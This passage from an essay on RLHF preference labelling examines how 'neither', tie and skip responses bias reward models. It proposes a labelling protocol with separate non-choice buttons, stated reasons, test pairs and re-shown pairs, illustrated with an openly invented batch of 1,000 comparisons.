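| Outside option | 1 and 0 | −2 and −3 | 0.22 and −0.78 |

The example assumes the outside-option formula is correct, so that formula recovers the true scores in the first two columns. Scoring rejections as ties distorts the unsafe pair most, making A look hardly better than B. Fitting the rejections for that pair with the Rao–Kupper formula requires a θ of about 13, compared with 1.7 for the sound pair. A θ that high would mean the unsafe answers are so alike that people can rarely tell them apart.

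Collecting more labels for the sound pair wouldn't solve the problem in the last column. The same three percentages fit a score of 0.22 for A if nobody skipped out of ignorance, 1 if 20% did, and 1.9 if 30% did. To choose among these scores, the developer has to know why people skipped.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved a related result about forced choices in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* Suppose labellers must pick A or B and split evenly. They may be undecided and choosing at random, half may firmly prefer A and half B, or they may want to answer "neither" and be choosing at random because they can't. If each person gives one anonymous label, the data look the same in all three cases.

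Asking the same people again shows which preferences are firm, because people with firm preferences repeat their answers. Adding an option to abstain shows how many would rather not choose. Saravanan and colleagues proved that a developer needs both kinds of data to measure the average preference, lasting disagreement and abstention together. However, their model puts ties, refusals and incomparability into one category, so it shows how many people decline to choose but not why.

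A single button can still be useful. In simulations for *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), letting people report that they were undecided made it much faster to learn their priorities, even though the response didn't distinguish indifference from a conflict between priorities. The simulated people had relatively simple priorities, and real people's priorities may be harder to learn.

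### Missing at random

Statisticians call labels *missing at random* if, among cases with the same recorded details, the missing labels would on average have been like the ones people gave. The skips can still follow a pattern. For example, Mei may skip long answers because she is tired. If she would have judged them as other labellers do, a developer who knows the length of each answer can adjust for her skips.

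Rejection breaks this condition because people skip when the answers are bad, and the scores should measure answer quality. In the example, dropping "neither" keeps 79% of responses to the sound pair but only 16% of responses to the unsafe pair. The reward model therefore gets less training on the unsafe answers, which most need correcting.

Dropping rejections can change the winner if the people who reject both answers have different preferences from everyone else. Suppose 50 labellers are strict about safety, and 40 of them prefer A to B. Another 50 are less strict, and only 20 of them prefer A. A leads by 60 to 40. If 80% of the strict labellers reject both answers and the rest choose as before, the remaining votes are 28 for A and 32 for B. The "gap of 1" in the table is correct only because the table's example assumes that people who reject a pair would otherwise have chosen like the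 rest.

Ignorance breaks the condition because of who skips rather than what they see. Ines's missing label would have been a guess, unlike a pharmacist's. If the 20% of labellers who know nothing about the subject had all guessed at random, A's share would have been

0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.68

Dropping their skips gives 73%, which is closer to what informed people think. Dropping skips therefore works well when labellers skip out of ignorance and enough informed labellers remain, but it loses the information in a rejection. An outside option keeps that information but counts ignorance as evidence against the answers. If labellers use the same button for ignorance and rejection, the developer has to accept one of these errors.

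*Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention* (2026) gives some evidence that people skip harder items more often. Ten people could classify or skip each of 2,999 consumer complaints. Their response rates ranged from about 75% to 97%. On average, they responded to 97.2% of the complaints whose category was easiest to predict and 82.7% of the hardest.

These labels could still be missing at random if the difficulty of the complaints explains all the skips, since a developer can estimate difficulty from the text. The experiment can't show whether it does, because the researchers used only the pattern of skips and replaced people's answers with the official categories. Classifying complaints also gives people nothing to reject, so we can learn more from these skips about ignorance and effort than about Ruth's motive.

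Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, studied chatbot users who say nothing about an answer. Users who copy an answer probably like it, but many who like an answer never copy it. Their method estimates both the probability that a user likes the answer and the probability that the user would copy an answer they liked.

Suppose these are 60% and 30%. Then 18% of users copy the answer and 82% do not. The share of those silent users who like it anyway is

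0.6 × 0.7 / 0.82 = 51%

The method therefore counts a silent user as about half a positive judgement and half a negative one. The researchers proved that this removes the bias if the estimated probabilities of a user liking an answer and of copying it if they like it are right. But the copying rate gives only the product of these two probabilities. A rate of 18% also fits an answer that 30% of users like and that 60% of those users copy, so developers need other information or assumptions to choose between the two explanations. The researchers tested the method on datasets with known ratings, some of which they hid according to a rule they had chosen. The method worked well there, but real users may be silent for reasons that the rule leaves out.

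A similar method for skips would have to estimate both how likely each labeller is to know the subject and how good the answers are. The developer would need separate evidence of labellers' knowledge, such as test questions, because many combinations of knowledge and answer quality could again produce the same skip rate.

### What remains untested on human skips

None of these experiments trained a reward model with an outside option on human "neither" responses, or compared all four treatments on the same human labels. LMArena's public votes, which separate "both bad" from ties, provide the data for a first test.

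A researcher could train one reward model with each treatment and then ask new labellers whether individual answers are acceptable. If labellers mostly choose "neither" to reject both answers, the outside-option model should give positive scores to the answers that people accept. If they often choose it because they don't know the subject, the model should underrate good answers on specialist subjects, and the error should be smaller when the new labellers know the subject.

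That test could detect the problem, but correcting the scores would require an estimate of how many people skipped for each reason. How much harm the error would do in practice is also unclear. In the example, skips due to ignorance lower both scores by the same 0.78, so the ranking of answers to one prompt doesn't change. But a developer who uses zero as the cutoff for showing an answer would withhold the borderline one and come close to withholding the good one.

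## How a labelling protocol can separate the motives

A developer can more easily find out why people skipped than an election researcher can, because labellers work under conditions that a secret ballot rules out.

### How labellers differ from voters

Voters cast secret ballots every few years, and officials publish the totals. Labellers, by contrast, work for pay through accounts that the developer can track. They may judge hundreds of pairs a week, and the results usually go to a company that publishes little about them. Several labellers often judge the same pair, and the developer can ask any of them for a reason.

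Some of these differences make protest a less likely explanation for a skip than for a spoiled ballot. Evo Morales's supporters could expect the public to understand their null votes in 2025, but a labeller who skips in protest has no such audience. Paying labellers per pair also encourages satisficing, or doing just enough to get by.

Because answers are not anonymous, the developer can look for patterns in one labeller's skips. But labellers who know this may hide an objection by pressing "cannot judge" or choosing at random, so a low count of open protests is weak evidence that labellers are content.

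A long record of one labeller's answers can still narrow down the motive. Suppose a labeller skips 30 of 40 medical pairs and only 2 of 60 others. If the medical pairs were spread evenly through the day, tiredness is an unlikely cause. The labeller may not know medicine, may object to medical work, or may have found both answers bad in all 30 pairs. If most other labellers accepted an answer in those pairs, bad answers are a less likely explanation. The developer has to ask the labeller whether the remaining cause is a lack of knowledge or an objection.

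### What labellers protest about

Labellers do have grievances. For *Data Work in Egypt*, Raymond, Neveux and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who do small tasks on online platforms, including labelling data for AI. Respondents earned an average of $1.22 an hour, and three quarters depended on the platforms to pay their bills. One worker recalled that people who complained together about a pay cut were banned. Another refused tasks on moral grounds, as Tomás does.

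Distressing content is another cause. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) cites a report on a lawsuit by Facebook content moderators in Kenya, who called their work "torture". *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026) cites a report on a former TikTok moderator who threatened to sue over alleged trauma. Labellers who compare unsafe answers may see similar material, although moderators decide what to remove rather than which answer is better.

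Contractors who rated answers from Google's Gemini could once skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*. In December 2024, Google reportedly told the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic to stop allowing this. Android Authority quotes the new instruction to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand". Engadget reported that raters also had to add a note saying they didn't know the subject, and could skip only if much of the information was missing or the content was harmful. If Google kept the notes with the ratings, it could still separate guesses from informed judgements. Without them, a pharmacist's rating of an answer about warfarin would look the same as one from a rater who had never heard of the drug.

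These accounts show that labellers have reasons to protest, but not how often they protest by skipping. A worker who refuses a job before opening it leaves no skip in the data, and one who fears a ban may say nothing. Developers therefore also need to let labellers complain anonymously to someone who doesn't control their pay or accounts. Anyone who finds the content distressing should be able to stop without losing money.

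### Six buttons and one question

The labelling screen should have a separate button for each kind of non-choice, with its definition beside it:

| Button | Definition on the screen |
|---|---|
| A is better | A is better overall, and a user could receive it |
| B is better | B is better overall, and a user could receive it |
| Equal | I have compared both answers, and neither is better overall |
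| Both unacceptable | A user should receive neither answer, even if one is less bad |
| Cannot judge | I lack the knowledge I need to compare them |
| Faulty task | The prompt, the answers or the instructions don't make sense, or I object to the task |

These definitions separate wrong answers, malformed answers and items that nobody could judge reliably, which *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* puts under one label. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) also recommends an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option. It advises developers to track how often people choose that option, because a high rate may point to ambiguous items or unclear criteria.

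The definition of "both unacceptable" needs particular care. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for reward models that handle images, annotators agreed more once the researchers told them to focus on major errors and omissions. They also judged whether each answer was correct before comparing the two, so they could mark both as wrong and still prefer one. This records more than a "both unacceptable" button does, but annotators must make two extra judgements for every pair.

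After any non-choice, the developer asks for the main reason and shows the same seven options in random order:

- there is no difference that matters
- each answer is better in a different way
- both answers have a serious fault
- I don't know enough about the subject
- the task is unclear or incomplete
- I object to this task
- I'd rather move on

Because the same list follows every button, a contradiction between the button and the answer chosen from the list can reveal confusion. Karl, who used "neither" to report that he had found no errors, might press "both unacceptable" and then choose "no difference that matters", so the developer would know to ask him again. The last option lets Mei, who is tired, say so.

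If naming a winner took only one click, the extra question could discourage labellers from answering "neither" or skipping. Labellers who name a winner should therefore also answer a short question, such as how much better the chosen answer is.

### An optional lean

Ruth, the emergency nurse, rejects both warfarin answers but thinks B is less dangerous. The developer can record this by asking people who didn't name a winner which answer they would choose if they had to, with "no lean" as an option. Ruth's lean is useful for ranking the answers, but Ines would be guessing.

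The developer should store leans separately from ordinary preferences because many will come from close or unfamiliar pairs. To test how label errors affect reward models, Wu (*Aligning to Illusions*, 2026) reversed 30% of the preferences in a public dataset. Reversing preferences on the closest pairs nearly destroyed what the reward models had learned, while reversing them on the clearest pairs left most of it intact.

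Reversed labels do more harm than guesses, since a guess between two answers is right about half the time. But the developer may miss this harm by relying on the usual measure of accuracy, which fell by only 0.9 percentage points when Wu reversed a random 10% of the labels. It is safer to train one reward model with the leans and another without them, then compare both on pairs that experts have judged.

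### Test pairs with known answers

Developers often hide test questions among ordinary ones to check whether labellers are careful. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that these questions need an unambiguous answer and should look like the rest of the work. They suggest using a reward model to find the pairs with the clearest winner, then asking experts to check them. Among the 10% of pairs where the reward model's confidence was highest, its choice matched the human label over 90% of the time on most of the six datasets they examined.

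An experiment with 90 annotators compared realistic test pairs with obvious attention checks, such as "Please select the first option". For each type of test, the results separated annotators who got every test question right from those who made a mistake. The two groups differed more in accuracy on the remaining questions when the tests were realistic pairs. Realistic pairs are therefore better at identifying careful annotators, though this comparison doesn't show that they make annotators more careful.

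Pairs with a clear winner can't show whether people use the non-choice buttons correctly. For that, the developer needs pairs where a non-choice is the right response:

| Test pair | Expected response | What another response may mean |
|---|---|---|
| The same answer twice, with a few words changed | Equal | The labeller didn't read both, or favours one side of the screen |
| Two plainly wrong answers, such as Lyon and Marseille for the capital of France | Both unacceptable | The labeller misunderstood the button or didn't check |
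| A specialist question outside the labeller's field | Cannot judge | The labeller is guessing, or knows more than the developer thought |

Labellers would easily recognise two identical answers as a test, so changing a few words makes the pair look more ordinary. Larger changes might give them a real reason to prefer one answer. People can also find reasons where none exist. In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson that Wu describes, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned its position as a reason.

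To use a question outside a labeller's field, the developer must know what that field is. Stated qualifications may not be reliable, since Raymond and colleagues found that some Egyptian workers thought hiding their degrees would help them get work. The developer can also check expertise using the optional lean. Suppose a labeller presses "cannot judge" on 12 medical test pairs, each with one answer that only a specialist would recognise as wrong, but leans towards the right answer on 10 of them. Someone guessing would do at least that well only about 2% of the time (79 chances in 4,096), so this labeller probably knows some medicine.

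Shared test pairs also make groups of labellers comparable. Wang and colleagues found that labellers from one company gave strong preferences more often in HelpSteer3-Preference, while those from another more often called an answer "slightly better". The companies may have trained people differently, or one group may have had easier prompts. If both groups had judged the same test pairs, the researchers could have told these explanations apart.

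A few test pairs aren't enough, because labellers can learn to recognise them. Liu and colleagues recommend between a few tens and a hundred. Adding more has a limited benefit, because labellers who know the pass mark may reduce their effort until they only just reach it. Under Liu and colleagues' formula, going from 25 to 100 pairs reduces the variance of the result, a measure of how much luck affects who passes, by roughly 60%. The variance would fall much faster if labellers kept up their effort.

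### Marking every defensible answer

Owen, the pharmacist, might think a careful person could reasonably choose either warfarin answer. If the screen accepts only one response, his choice looks the same as a firm preference. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem in tests of AI systems that rate outputs in place of people. It compared asking raters for one option with asking them to mark every option they find reasonable. The published version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), uses the term *rating indeterminacy* for cases where more than one rating is reasonable.

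Suppose 100 people must answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a comment is toxic. Of these, 40 firmly think yes, 20 firmly think no, and 40 find both answers reasonable. If 10 of the last 40 choose "yes" and 30 choose "no", the result is 50 to 50. A group with 50 firm believers on each side would give the same result, although 80 people in the first group would accept "yes".

Adding a "maybe" option for people who find both answers reasonable solves the problem. Guerdan and colleagues proved that when each rater picks one option, the ratings show which sets of answers people find reasonable only if every possible set has its own option, even if raters make no mistakes. In their simulations, one rating per item with a complete list of options was as useful for choosing an AI judge as three ratings per item with an incomplete list. The simulated raters made no mistakes, but real people might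 make more mistakes with a longer list.

They also studied a dataset of online comments in which one category combined "not toxic" with "hard to say". Nobody knew how many people who chose that category would also have accepted "toxic", so the researchers tried several assumptions. If none would have, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the best of five AI judges. If 30% would have, Mistral Small was best. It matched people's decisions on whether to allow a comment 84% of the time, against 55% for Claude Sonnet 3.5. Because the category combined two kinds of response, the researchers couldn't tell from the data which judge to use.

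A protocol can let annotators mark every verdict they find defensible. Someone who thinks either answer could reasonably be preferred could then mark both "A is better" and "B is better", while someone who finds the answers equal would mark only "Equal". An annotator who can't judge the pair might mark every verdict, so the protocol still needs a "cannot judge" button. The extra work is probably worthwhile only for pairs where somebody has said that each answer is better in a different way.

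### Showing the pair again

Labellers may not know whether the reason they give for skipping or choosing "neither" is the real one. The developer can test the reason by changing something relevant to it and showing them the pair again. Labellers who said they didn't know the subject see a note about it, and those who said they rejected both answers see a repaired version of one.

People also change their answers when they see the same item again. In one dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, the same person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The developer should therefore show the original pair again to some randomly chosen labellers and the changed pair to the rest, and count only the difference between the two groups as an effect of the change. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend placing at least 20 other items between showings and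 using a different session if possible.

Repeating an unchanged pair wouldn't reveal Karl's mistake, because he would misread the button the same way each time. Test pairs and contradictory reasons are better for finding this kind of misunderstanding.

### Paying for time

A fixed payment for each pair rewards skipping, even if it is the same for every button. At 50 cents a pair, a labeller who spends a minute on each earns $30 an hour, while one who skips a pair every ten seconds earns $180. Withholding payment for skips would encourage guessing instead. Paying by the hour removes both incentives, though the developer then needs to set a reasonable pace.

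Any bonus should depend only on test pairs, including those where a non-choice is correct. That differs from Shah and Zhou's rule, under which a skip never increases the bonus. The developer also shouldn't reduce pay because a labeller presses "cannot judge" often.

Speed alone is a poor measure of effort. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that annotators often decided before they finished reading. On average, they skipped about 22 words in the answer they rejected and 16 in the one they chose, perhaps because they recognised the worse answer early. A labeller who rejects two dangerous answers within seconds may have judged them carefully enough.

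### One batch of 1,000 comparisons

The numbers in this example are invented. Labellers judge 1,000 pairs, with one person for each pair. They name a winner in 760 and press another button in 240, for these reasons:

| Main reason | Equal | Both unacceptable | Cannot judge | Faulty task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No difference that matters | 46 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 52 |
| Each better in a different way | 26 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 32 |
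| Both have a serious fault | 4 | 56 | 0 | 2 | 62 |
| Don't know the subject | 4 | 2 | 38 | 0 | 44 |
| Task unclear or incomplete | 0 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 20 |
| Object to this task | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Rather move on | 10 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 22 |
| Total | 90 | 70 | 60 | 20 | 240 |

The developer classifies all 8 objections and all 22 "rather move on" responses by the reason given, regardless of which button the labeller pressed. In another 178 cases, the button and the reason agree. In the remaining 32 they conflict, so the developer explains the buttons and asks the same labellers again. This time 12 name a winner, 6 say the answers are equal, 8 reject both and 6 say they cannot judge.

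The next table shows the final counts and what the developer does with each kind of response.

| Response | Number | Use in training | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A winner | 772 | Ordinary preference | None |
| Equal | 52 | Tie, in a formula that models ties | None |
| Each better in a different way | 26 | Leave out of the overall comparison | Ask which answer is safer and which is more useful |
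| Both unacceptable | 64 | "Neither", in the outside-option formula | An expert writes a better answer |
| Cannot judge | 44 | No effect on the scores | A specialist judges the pair |
| Faulty task | 12 | None | Repair the prompt or instructions |
| Objection | 8 | None | Somebody reviews the complaint, and another labeller judges the pair |
| Rather move on | 22 | None | Offer a break and ask another labeller |

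If the protocol had used a single "neither / skip" button, the developer would have had 240 unexplained responses. Counting them all as rejections would lower a typical score in the outside-option formula by about ln(240 / 64) = 1.3, if every pair had the same mix of responses. Deleting them all would lose the 64 rejections among them.

Specialists then judge the 44 pairs that the first labellers couldn't. They name a winner in 30, call 4 equal and reject both answers in 10. The answers in those 10 pairs were unacceptable too, but the first labellers didn't know enough to notice. The specialists' judgements go into the training data under the same rules.

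To check the stated reasons, the developer returns to the 38 people who pressed "cannot judge" and said they didn't know the subject, and shows each of them the same pair again. Half also get a note about the subject, and 12 of these 19 now name a winner, compared with 4 of the 19 who see the pair without a note. Lack of information therefore explains many of these responses, though a short note may not be enough for a difficult medical question.

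The developer does the same with the 56 pairs from people who rejected both answers because of a serious fault. Twenty-eight people see their pair with one answer repaired, and 20 of them accept the repaired answer. The other 28 see the original pair again, and 3 of them now accept an answer. Most of these people were probably rejecting the answers rather than the task.

Test pairs help to estimate how many rejections labellers missed. Suppose that, over several batches, they press "both unacceptable" on 80% of plainly wrong pairs and 1% of sound ones. They pressed it on 7% of this batch, so if *u* is the true share of unacceptable pairs,

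0.07 = 0.80*u* + 0.01(1 − *u*)

and *u* is about 7.6%, or 76 pairs. Labellers would have caught about 61 of these and missed 15, while wrongly rejecting 9 sound pairs. Faults in ordinary answers are usually harder to see than those in test pairs, so the number missed is probably higher.

### Cost and extra buttons

Much of this checking is cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that, at 50 cents a label, repeating 5% of the items in a 10,000-label project would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. At the same rate, the original labels in the invented batch cost $500. The 100 test pairs, 94 second showings, 32 repeated questions and 30 replacement labels would cost another $128, or about 26% more.

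Expert work costs much more. If a specialist charges $5 to judge a pair and $10 to write a better answer, judging the 44 pairs that labellers couldn't judge and writing better answers for the 64 they rejected would cost $860. A developer with less money could send experts a random sample, or start with subjects such as medicine, where a bad answer can do serious harm. It could also stop showing pairs a second time once the stated reasons had proved mostly reliable over several batches.

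A single batch may be too small to assess individual labellers. If ten people split it, each sees about ten test pairs, fewer than Liu and colleagues recommend. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest at least 15 to 20 repeated items per person. The developer can combine several batches to reach these numbers.

Six buttons may also cause more mistakes than three. To find out, the developer can randomly assign each labeller to one of two screens, one with all six buttons and one with only "A is better", "B is better" and "No winner", followed by the list of reasons. If labellers with six buttons do worse on the same test pairs, the shorter screen is better. That screen still records the stated reason, but the developer can no longer detect confusion by comparing the reason with the button.

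### Unreliable reasons and mixed motives

Labellers may give a false reason for skipping a question or answering "neither", especially if they think the true reason will lead to less work. Someone who admits to not knowing medicine may expect fewer medical tasks, and someone who objects to a question may fear a ban. Promising not to punish any response will help only if labellers believe it, so the developer should also compare their stated reasons with their behaviour. For example, a labeller who reports a lack of knowledge but skips mainly in the last hour of work, whatever the subject, is probably tired.

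People can also be sincerely wrong about their reasons. Wu asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses and then explain their choice. On four trials per person, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected and presented it as their choice. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected response.

Wu's experiment studied explanations for choosing a winner, which may differ from reasons for declining to choose. Its explanation page showed only one response, so people couldn't compare the two. Asking labellers for their reason immediately, while both responses and the selected button are still visible, should make mistaken explanations less likely. Some will remain, so a change in a labeller's behaviour when they see the pair again is better evidence than the stated reason alone.

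A labeller may also have more than one motive. Mei may be tired and know little about warfarin, so a note might help her only if she reads it at the start of the day. The developer could test this by showing the note to some labellers early in the day and to others late, and comparing each group with labellers who work at the same time without the note. If the note helps only early, both tiredness and lack of knowledge matter.

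If Ruth shares Tomás's doubts about the job, she should be able to give them as a second reason, because the developer can act on both. If she accepts a repaired answer, the developer can use her original rejection in training and still pass on her complaint.
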